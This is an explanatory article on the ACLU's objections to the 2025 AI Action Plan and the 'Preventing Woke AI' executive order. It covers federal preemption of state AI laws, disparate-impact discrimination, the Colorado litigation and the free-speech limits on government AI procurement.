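# The ACLU's opposition to America's AI Action Plan and the "Preventing Woke AI" order

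## What did the plan and the order require, and what did the ACLU object to?

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, recommends steps federal agencies can take to speed up the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). On the same day, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." "Woke" is a mostly hostile label for left-leaning views on race and gender. The order directs agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots, which developers train on text to answer questions and write. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the plan the day it was published.

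The ACLU is a nonprofit, founded in 1920, that defends constitutional rights in the United States, mostly by suing governments and lobbying legislators. It works on free speech and on racial and sexual equality, and the plan and the order touch on both.

### Plans, orders and statutes

A statute is a law that Congress passes, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, that such an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it. Courts can also set aside what an agency does to carry out an order, so plaintiffs often challenge the agency's action instead of the order itself.

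The plan ranks below both. Its introduction, which Ernest Chiang reproduces on his website, calls the contents "policy recommendations" and carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. Built In's *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect* noted that none of the suggestions was legally binding yet. Kratsios told reporters, however, that the administration could implement the whole agenda within six months to a year. The recommendations have no effect until agencies act on them, but the heads of most agencies answer to the president, so they have good reason to act.

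Procurement is the government's buying of goods and services. Much like any customer, the government can set terms for the software it buys, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the sale. A president can therefore change what agencies buy, within the limits of the procurement statutes, without asking Congress for a law on what companies may sell.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which ranks higher under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two forms. Federal law can displace state law expressly, or courts can infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose, for instance when nobody could obey both laws at once. In either case, courts look for the purpose of Congress. An agency has no preemptive power of its own. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal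 Preemption* (2017) cites the Supreme Court's rule that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it. The wording comes from the Court's 1986 decision in a case against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable services. The plan assigns the FCC to look at state AI laws.

### Three provisions of the plan

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the plan's full text, opens with a section on red tape. It says the federal government should keep AI-related funding away from states with "burdensome AI regulations" but leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold innovation back too much.

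The plan therefore recommends that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, work with agencies that have discretion over AI-related funding. Those agencies should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award the money, and limit the funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness" of the award. The plan also recommends that the FCC evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934.

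The plan does not define a burdensome law or a prudent one. "May hinder" is a low bar, although the same recommendation includes the words "consistent with applicable law", which should hold agencies to the conditions Congress has written for each program. A state that loses funding still keeps its law, so a funding cut is not preemption in the strict sense. The FCC review comes closer, since a commission that found a conflict might then declare the state law displaced, but the recommendation calls only for an evaluation.

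The provision on discrimination concerns the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released it in early 2023 after years of public comments and workshops. The plan recommends that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for programs that aim to widen the representation and fair treatment of disadvantaged groups. The framework is voluntary, even for federal agencies, according to Government Executive's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025), although some lawmakers had introduced bills to make agencies use it.

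This recommendation appears under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". In that section, America's AI Action Plan says that government policy must not interfere with free expression in AI. A former senior AI official at a federal agency, speaking anonymously to Government Executive, saw a contradiction in protecting speech by removing particular topics.

The contracting provision, a single sentence under the same heading, recommends new procurement guidelines so that the government contracts only with developers of frontier LLMs (the most capable ones) "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan does not define "objective" or "top-down". The next item is a study of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, so the drafters were plainly aware that a government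 can distort what AI systems tell people, at least in China's case.

### The order, step by step

Trump's order turned the plan's sentence on contracting into a directive with deadlines and penalties. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) begins with his reasons. He argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideological biases or social agendas in a model can distort its output. He calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies and "an existential threat to reliable AI".

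The order gives three examples without naming the companies involved. When users requested pictures of Vikings, the Pope or America's founders, one model gave these figures a different race or sex. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" another person (refer to someone as the wrong gender) even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example matches Google's image generator of February 2024, which Google soon took down and fixed.

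DEI in AI, as Trump defined it for the order, covers four things:

- the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex;
- the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output;
- the incorporation of concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism";
- discrimination on the basis of race or sex.

These items differ in kind. Hardly anyone would defend a model that falsifies facts or discriminates, but the item on concepts covers ideas, some of them academic. Critical race theory studies how racism works through law and institutions, and intersectionality is the view that disadvantages of race, sex and class compound one another. On a broad reading, a model "incorporates" unconscious bias if it treats unconscious bias as real. The definition also appears in the order's statement of purpose rather than its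 section of definitions, which leaves some doubt about how strictly an agency has to apply it.

The order requires agency heads to procure only LLMs that developers have built in accordance with its two Unbiased AI Principles.

*Truth-seeking* means a model must answer truthfully when a user wants factual information or analysis. It must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and admit uncertainty when good information is missing or the evidence conflicts.

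*Ideological neutrality* requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

Under that last allowance, a user who asks for a speech in favor of affirmative action can have one, because the request prompted the slant. A developer can also, it seems, keep a judgment in the model if users can readily see it. Similarly, OMB's guidance must let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing such things as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user types), specifications or evaluations. The guidance should avoid, where practicable, making them hand over model weights, the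 numbers that encode what a model has learned. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn’t even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only makes developers disclose one, according to the agency's report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). His reading fits the half of the principle about developers well but the half about models less well, since the ban on manipulating responses in favor of DEI has no exception for disclosed manipulation.

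In the order, Trump gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to issue guidance to agencies. The guidance had to account for technical limits, leave vendors some latitude, and list factors for agencies to consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to LLMs they develop themselves and to other kinds of AI. It also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, which by statute include those for intelligence, weapons and military command. Once OMB issued the guidance, agencies had to include a term requiring compliance with the principles in each new federal contract for an LLM, and add the term to existing contracts where practicable.

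A vendor that breaks the term gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract for that reason, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model. The order doesn't specify or cap the amount, which could be large for a company whose model runs in many agency systems and hard to estimate when it signs the contract.

The order requires nothing of AI sold on the private market. Trump wrote in the statement of purpose that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but that as a buyer it has an obligation to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. That wording does not bar such regulation, and a purchasing rule can affect other customers if a developer prefers to maintain one model for everyone. The former official who spoke to Government Executive thought developers might instead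 build separate versions for agencies and the public.

### The administration's case

The administration presented all this as quality control. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the aim as reliable, objective information for Americans and warns that ideological bias erodes public trust in AI. Kratsios told reporters on a call that for Americans to adopt AI and benefit from it, the systems must "reflect truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias", according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). At the signing, Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

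Sacks gave the fullest explanation. He is a venture capitalist who served as Trump's "AI and crypto czar" until late March 2026, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reports that he designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser. Sacks told reporters that the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, would write contract language requiring vendors to meet a standard of accuracy and truthfulness. Of the ideologies the White House had in mind, he said, "really DEI is the main one".

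Sacks's complaint began with the Google images. He said in 2024 that the company's AI could not give accurate answers because it was "so programmed with diversity and inclusion" (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025, *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist*). Sacks turned to Chris Rufo, a conservative strategist known for fighting DEI programs at colleges and workplaces, for the definition of "woke". Rufo said he had also helped find DEI ideologies in the "operating constitutions" of AI systems, presumably the written principles that some developers use to shape a model's behavior.

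Google explained the failure differently. The Star reported that, according to the company, its engineers had overcorrected for image technology that tended to favor lighter-skinned people without adjustment. Marc Andreessen, an investor and Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional". Nobody disputes that the pictures were wrong or that Google had adjusted the system, but there is disagreement about the purpose of the adjustment. This matters for reading the order because the neutrality principle forbids judgments that developers encode *intentionally*. A developer acts intentionally by correcting a skew in the training data but not by leaving it alone, though the truth-seeking principle could still apply to a skew that produces false answers.

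Sacks later applied the same reasoning to state laws. In December 2025 he criticized Colorado for outlawing algorithmic discrimination, which he took to include any disparate impact (when a tool that looks neutral burdens a protected group more heavily than others). In an interview covered by Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he argued that such laws push developers to add a "DEI layer" to their models and raise First Amendment concerns of their own. Each side therefore accuses the other of using government power to shape what AI produces.

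### The ACLU's statement

The ACLU published its response on July 23, 2025, under the name of Cody Venzke, then a senior policy counsel. Venzke worked on privacy and technology in the ACLU's political advocacy department and had earlier been an FCC attorney, according to his ACLU biography.

Venzke objected most strongly to the plan's treatment of state law. He described the plan as directing the FCC to review "and potentially override" state AI laws and as cutting off AI-related money to states with robust protections. He said this would stifle local efforts to shield people from biased systems in employment, education, health care and policing. He also said the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress", which had rejected the same approach when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a major bill. Seventeen Republican governors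 had opposed the moratorium too. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) notes that the House had passed the moratorium before the Senate removed it, which Venzke did not mention.

Venzke's statement is stronger than the plan's wording. The plan calls for the FCC to evaluate state rules but doesn't mention overriding them, and it calls for agencies to limit funds where state rules may interfere with an award. Venzke was describing where he expected the recommendations to lead, which is fair in a press statement, but anyone who read only the statement would think the plan more definite than it is.

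He was more careful about the risk framework, saying that the deletions "could preclude" developers from considering discriminatory and unfair harms and might dismantle some of the only existing safeguards against AI that reproduces social bias. He hedged most on speech, saying that the contracting provision "may have downstream impacts on free speech", "potentially censoring" the treatment of race, gender, climate or inequality in AI output. The ACLU warned that a contracting rule could end up restricting what models tell people, but it did not claim that the plan violated the First Amendment.

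The ACLU ends its statement by demanding that the administration "immediately rescind these harmful and unlawful actions" and make sure that states and the federal government have robust safeguards. The plan's recommendations had no legal force yet, so "unlawful" makes more sense as a description of what agencies would do if they followed them. The administration did not comply, and in October 2026 it was still promoting the plan and listing the order on its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

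Venzke's statement never mentions that order. The phrase he quoted, "free from top-down ideological bias", comes from the plan and does not appear in the order. This may be because the White House released the plan earlier in the day, before Trump signed the order. The press linked his statement to the order anyway. Government Executive correctly attributed Venzke's words to a statement on the plan, but its headline connected "downstream impacts" to "Trump's order".

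The worry also applies to the order, which puts the plan's contracting idea into effect. But in its statement, the ACLU did not assess the order's disclosure option, its allowance for judgments that users prompt, or the time it gives vendors to fix a violation, all of which affect how much speech the rule would restrict. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group where Venzke had once worked, did address the neutrality requirement that day, calling it "an impossible, vague standard" in comments to Axios.

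## Why does the ACLU say the plan weakens protection against discrimination?

An automated tool can disadvantage women or a racial group even when its data doesn't include sex or race. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on ten years of its own files. The tool will favor traits that successful applicants had in common, such as certain colleges, certain neighborhoods or an unbroken work history, and these often correlate with race or sex. Women are more likely than men to have taken time off for children, so a tool that marks down gaps in employment will mark down more women, even if the company deleted the column for sex. And if the company's managers preferred men during those ten years, the tool will reproduce that preference too, because the hiring records are its only basis for rating applicants.

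### Disparate impact in numbers

This is disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of their race or sex.

If a screening tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 36 of 100 from another, the ratio of the pass rates is 36/60, or 0.6. Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of disparate impact, so this tool would have to pass at least 48 people from the second group to meet the threshold. The four-fifths test is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the number of applicants. With 100 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand times. With five in each group, a tool that passes three people from one and two from the other also fails, even though one more pass in the second group would make the rates equal.

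Even if the ratio is low, the employer can defend the tool under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, by arguing that it measures something the job requires. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less impact. If gaps in employment don't predict how well people do the job, the employer in the example has a weak defense.

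In April 2025, before the plan came out, Trump had already ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability. He could not repeal Title VII by order, so applicants can still sue. But a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, and almost never knows the pass rates. The ACLU cares about state laws largely because they can provide that information by requiring companies to test their tools or notify the people affected.

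### The states and the failed moratorium

Venzke (2025) made the argument at greater length in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution*, published in Tech Policy Press a week after his July 23 statement for the ACLU. He credits the states with leading on AI in housing, education, employment and credit while Congress made little progress. In early July, the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. Three weeks later, the plan proposed to discourage the same laws through funding and the FCC. Venzke argued that neither the moratorium nor the plan would have replaced the state laws it displaced with any safeguards.

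The vote is good evidence that the moratorium had almost no open support in the Senate. It is weaker as a legal argument, because leaving a provision out of a bill does not take away power that agencies already have. "Nothing in its place" also needs qualification, because the plan did not change Title VII, which applies to hiring decisions whether a person or a program makes them. But the duties that apply before anyone sues, such as testing and notice, would disappear.

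### The legal case against the plan

Venzke's first legal argument rests on the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution under which Congress attaches conditions to the money it gives states. Courts require that a state have clear notice of the conditions when it accepts the money, and that the conditions relate to the purpose of the funding. Suppose a state accepts a grant for rural broadband and learns two years later that its law on hiring algorithms counts against it. The state had no notice of that condition when it accepted the grant, and a hiring law has little to do with broadband.

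The notice argument is strong for money a state has already accepted. Venzke wrote that the plan would impose conditions on existing funding retroactively, but the plan's phrase "funding decisions" could mean only future awards. An agency could solve the notice problem by announcing its terms in advance. It would still have to show that the terms were related to the purpose of the funding, though the Supreme Court has been lenient about that. In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, reasoning that the money and the drinking age both concerned safe travel.

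His second argument is that Congress has given the FCC authority only over particular technologies, and AI is not among them. Courts have repeatedly stopped the commission from exceeding that authority, most recently over broadband internet service. Some courts have let a "federal policy of nonregulation" displace state law, which would suit an administration that wants AI left unregulated. But Venzke says the technology in those cases was inseparable from something the FCC does regulate, as with telephone calls made over the internet. A résumé screener has no such connection to a technology the FCC regulates.

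The main reply, which Venzke reported without naming who made it, is that few federal funds are "AI-related" and a state law would matter only if it hindered a funded program's effectiveness, so the plan would affect very little. Venzke conceded that the plan says this but argued that officials could stretch its words. "AI-related" might include school technology, rural broadband and local cybersecurity, and a law might "hinder" a program just by slowing it down, as civil-rights reporting rules or testing requirements for developers could. He pointed to the administration's record of withdrawing money from New York over immigration policy and from universities over student protests.

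Both sides have a point. The conditions are probably lawful if agencies read them narrowly, but few state laws would then be at risk. A broad reading would put many laws at risk, but it would also weaken the link between the condition and the funding, giving a state a better chance in court. Venzke acknowledged that the plan's legality would depend on how agencies carried it out. A broad reading could still work without being upheld in court if a state would rather drop a law than risk its broadband money.

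### The ACLU's allies

Other groups also saw the plan as reviving the moratorium. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, made the comparison in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), published the day the plan was released. EPIC also raised an objection that the ACLU had not. It objected that the plan calls for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to set aside Biden-era enforcement actions that "unduly burden AI innovation". In *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America also described an attempt to revive the moratorium. He said the FCC would judge which states lose funds, which combines two separate recommendations.

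The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Center for Democracy and Technology both belonged to the People's AI Action Plan, a coalition of more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil-rights groups that launched just before the White House released its own plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, announced the coalition and published a list of members, which does not include the ACLU. The coalition later grew to more than 130 groups, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its founding statement is broader and vaguer than the ACLU's case, covering jobs, energy, monopolies and children's safety and leaving concrete proposals to the members.

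### Would deleting words from the framework matter?

The ACLU's other civil-rights objection was to removing references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so removing them would not end any legal requirement, and a company that tests its hiring tool for bias could continue.

The framework might still cover harmful bias after the deletion. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists "fair, with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. That item doesn't depend on the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion", so an editor who removed only the three topics the plan names could leave it alone, though an editor with a broader idea of DEI might change or remove it. Editors could also easily disagree about the summary's warning that AI can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable" outcomes.

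Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight when legislators refer to it in laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, gave companies a defense in some cases if they followed the NIST framework. If NIST removed bias from the framework, a company could meet such a standard without checking for bias. The changes could therefore give developers less reason to consider discrimination. The ACLU's claim that they "could preclude" developers from considering it is too strong, since developers would still be free to do so.

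None of this had happened by the summer of 2026. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page described version 1.0 as under revision. In August, more than a year after the plan, NIST still reported that a revised version was "in progress". The original text remained available.

### The December 2025 order

The campaign against state laws moved faster. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which turned the plan's cautious recommendations into instructions. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, goes through its main steps:

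- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department identifies burdensome laws, and in particular any that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- States with onerous laws lose access to certain broadband money, and agencies look for other grants they can make conditional.
- The FCC considers a federal disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and the FTC treats required alterations of truthful output as deception.
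- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI rules but spare those on child safety, data centers and the states' own procurement.

The broadband provision nearly made Venzke's hypothetical real. It covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left in a federal broadband program after states have paid to build networks. Congress created that program in 2021 without mentioning AI laws.

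Trump defended the order by arguing that a company cannot build a national business under 50 sets of rules. If investors "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states, you can forget it," he said, as Fine Day Radio reported in *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*. In a written statement quoted in Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts*, he added that China would otherwise catch up and that some states were trying to embed DEI in AI models. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that the order aims to cut compliance costs, especially for start-ups.

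A start-up that sells one hiring tool nationwide does have to learn every state's definitions and deadlines, and a large rival can spread that expense over far more sales. But 50 rulebooks were a prediction. According to Fine Day Radio, four states (Colorado, California, Utah and Texas) had passed laws with some general rules for AI. The argument also supports any single standard, however protective. Congress could satisfy it with a strict national rule against algorithmic discrimination, but the administration wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard.

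The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that the Constitution gives a president no power to preempt state AI laws by order and that Congress had not delegated any. That's right, but the order mostly avoids the problem by relying on lawsuits, grant conditions and a request to Congress. The Brennan Center thought the real aim was to intimidate states. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, a coalition of civil-rights groups warned of biased products that disproportionately harm Black people and other people of color.

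### Colorado

The first test came in Colorado, whose 2024 act was the broadest state law on how businesses use AI for decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. It required developers and the companies using their tools to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act on April 9, 2026, and two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side.

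The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment, by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The first claim is more far-reaching. The department reasoned that a developer who must avoid unequal results will end up adjusting outputs by race or sex. Some fixes would do that, such as setting a lower passing score for one group, which Title VII itself forbids. But a company that stops counting gaps in employment, because they predict nothing, applies the same rule to everyone and may still raise the ratio from 0.6. If a court accepted the first claim in full, Title VII's own disparate-impact rule would be vulnerable too. The challenge to the diversity exemption is narrower and easier to defend, since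 the exemption does permit unequal treatment.

No court decided either claim. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might replace the law. Legislators did replace it, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. The new law relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC objected that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

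Businesses had lobbied against Colorado's act from the start, and the state postponed it in August 2025, before the December order. The federal lawsuit surely added to the pressure.

On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal singled out Colorado's ban after the state had repealed it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and it would not bind a court even if the FTC adopted it.

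The proposal comes from the December order's phrase "truthful outputs", and the hiring tool shows what is wrong with that phrase. A tool trained to predict whom the company's managers would have hired may do so accurately without accurately predicting who would do the job well. Correcting for the managers' bias could make its outputs more truthful.

### Other states, and Congress

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to withhold money from any state over its AI laws. States had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, including some from Republicans. But legislators had turned from broad measures that held developers accountable for bias to bills on chatbots, children and catastrophic risks, partly because governors had vetoed or derailed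 the broad measures as too hard on the industry.

Connecticut is a partial exception. Under a law that has applied since October 1, 2026, an employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by pointing out that an automated system made the decision (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The law preserves existing liability but does not require anyone to test a tool in advance.

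The Justice Department also filed a statement in xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on whether to block the law but warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and did not discuss whether its claims were likely to succeed. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

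The ACLU also turned its attention to Congress, which, unlike the president, can block state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ACLU objected that this could block antidiscrimination requirements for developers, along with privacy and safety laws. Jina John, its senior policy counsel for AI, urged Congress not to give technology companies "a blank check" to operate without state oversight.

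The two representatives' FRONTIER Act is worded more narrowly and would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws and regulate the companies that use AI, so Colorado could hold an employer liable for a biased screening tool. But the ban on auditing rules might prevent a state from requiring the tool's developer to commission an outside bias audit. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten to move toward floor preemption.

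## Does requiring "neutral" AI from government contractors restrict free speech?

The ACLU's July 2025 statement makes its free-speech objection in one sentence, in which Cody Venzke warns that the contracting provision "may have downstream impacts on free speech", "potentially censoring" what AI says about race, gender, climate or inequality. "Downstream" suggests that the harm would reach people who have nothing to do with federal contracts. For example, a chatbot might answer a student's question about segregation differently because its developer also sells to the government.

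Venzke did not explain how the effect would get from an agency's contract to the student's chatbot. It would take four steps:

1. A developer wants federal contracts enough to accept terms it dislikes.
2. The terms disfavor particular views.
3. Keeping a separate model for the government costs too much.
4. The developer therefore changes the model that everyone uses.

### The evidence for each step

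Developers have a financial reason to comply. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company later estimated that losing all its work with federal agencies and defense contractors would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. But Anthropic had put that business at risk by refusing a contract term, so developers don't always comply.

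The terms disfavor particular views on race and gender. The order bans "ideological dogmas" in general, but the only one Trump named is DEI, along with ideas he associates with it, such as systemic racism. The ACLU's mention of climate has weaker support. It comes from the plan's recommendation to edit NIST's risk framework, and R Street, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the words "climate change" do not appear in that framework. An agency would have to stretch the order's truth-seeking principle to object to mainstream climate science.

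The evidence on cost is mixed. Separate government models already exist. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, which has different safeguards and a looser usage policy than the public version. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer it to all three branches of government. A developer can also adjust a model for one customer by rewriting its system prompt, which costs very little.

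However, some agencies use the same models as the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. The order also concerns how developers build a model, so a new system prompt might not satisfy an agency that objected to how the model was trained.

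There is no public evidence for the last step in the ACLU's argument, that any vendor has changed a public model because of the order. Such a change would be hard to spot because developers revise their models often and seldom explain why a model now answers a question about race differently. For now, the argument is a plausible prediction, which Venzke appropriately qualified with "may" and "potentially."

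### What a government buyer may demand

No company has a constitutional right to a federal contract, but the government cannot make a company give up its free speech to get one. Lawyers call a contract term that requires this an unconstitutional condition. Four Supreme Court decisions help distinguish such terms from ordinary ones.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules that stopped federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. The government could decide what was said in its own program, and clinics could still discuss abortion outside the program with other money. By much the same reasoning, an agency could decide what a chatbot on its website tells people about passports or benefits.

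*Rust* is also a problem for the third step in the ACLU's argument. The Court allowed the government to require that clinics keep their abortion counseling physically and financially separate from the funded work, even though this was a real burden. A court would probably also reject a developer's complaint about the expense of running two models.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), however, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that a group could not hold an opinion only during its funded work, so the government was using the money to control what the group said elsewhere.

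The order is closer to *Rust*, since its contract term applies to the model an agency buys. The plan's wording is broader. It would limit contracts to developers "who ensure that their systems are objective", and those systems could include ones sold to the public. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) also described the order broadly, as making companies that do business with the government strip AI models of "ideological agendas". A contract term that reached a vendor's public products would be hard to defend under the 2013 decision. The question is more difficult when a developer has a single model for everyone, because a term that covers only the government's purchase also changes the answers the public gets. The government could reply that the developer was free to offer agencies a variant.

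*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) concerned a trash hauler in Kansas who lost his county contract after criticizing the commissioners. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though judges must weigh the speech against the government's interest in getting its work done. Under *Umbehr*, an agency could not normally drop an AI company because its chief executive had criticized the president. The decision gives much less protection to a company whose model fails a specification in the contract. The Court did not decide whether companies bidding for a first contract have the same protection.

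The last decision, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), came from a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association because of its gun advocacy. The Court held unanimously that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The order does not require developers to change their public chatbots. But if an official privately told a vendor to do so or lose its contract, *Vullo* would be the vendor's best precedent. The order's decommissioning costs would make such a threat more serious.

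### Is the order censorship?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took a stronger position than the ACLU. In August 2025 it called the order a "blatant attempt to censor" the development of LLMs. EFF granted that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoints, but argued that the government may not use that power to influence what the public can get. It wrote that features companies add to win lucrative contracts "often roll down to the user".

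EFF's test is stricter on the government than the one in the case law. Suppliers routinely adapt to large customers, so nearly any big purchase influences what the public can buy. Under the 2013 decision, the question is whether the government has attached a condition to speech outside its program, which is harder to show.

EFF also argued that the order would make models less accurate. It noted that over 90 percent of AI-generated images of judges showed men, while women are 34 percent of real judges. To correct this, a developer would have to deliberately change how its system represents the sexes. Trump's definition of DEI includes the "manipulation" of sexual representation, so an agency might count the correction as a violation even though it made the images more accurate.

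Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned that letting the government decide what the principles mean in practice "is where things always get hairy", according to R Street. R Street similarly argued that the definition of bias could change with each administration. A future president could keep the rule but target, say, skepticism about climate change instead of DEI.

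Nevertheless, R Street thought the plan and the order were unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment, because neither directly regulates how companies make or use LLMs. It criticized the order on policy grounds, saying it would set a dangerous precedent and create new costs for developers. R Street was more worried about state laws like Colorado's, which would apply to private companies whether or not they sold anything to the government. It is right that companies have a choice about contracts that they don't have about laws, though turning down the largest buyer in the country is expensive.

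The administration argues in the White House fact sheet that the order protects users from biased output. In its view, developers had already distorted what AI tells people, and the government is only refusing to pay for that distortion.

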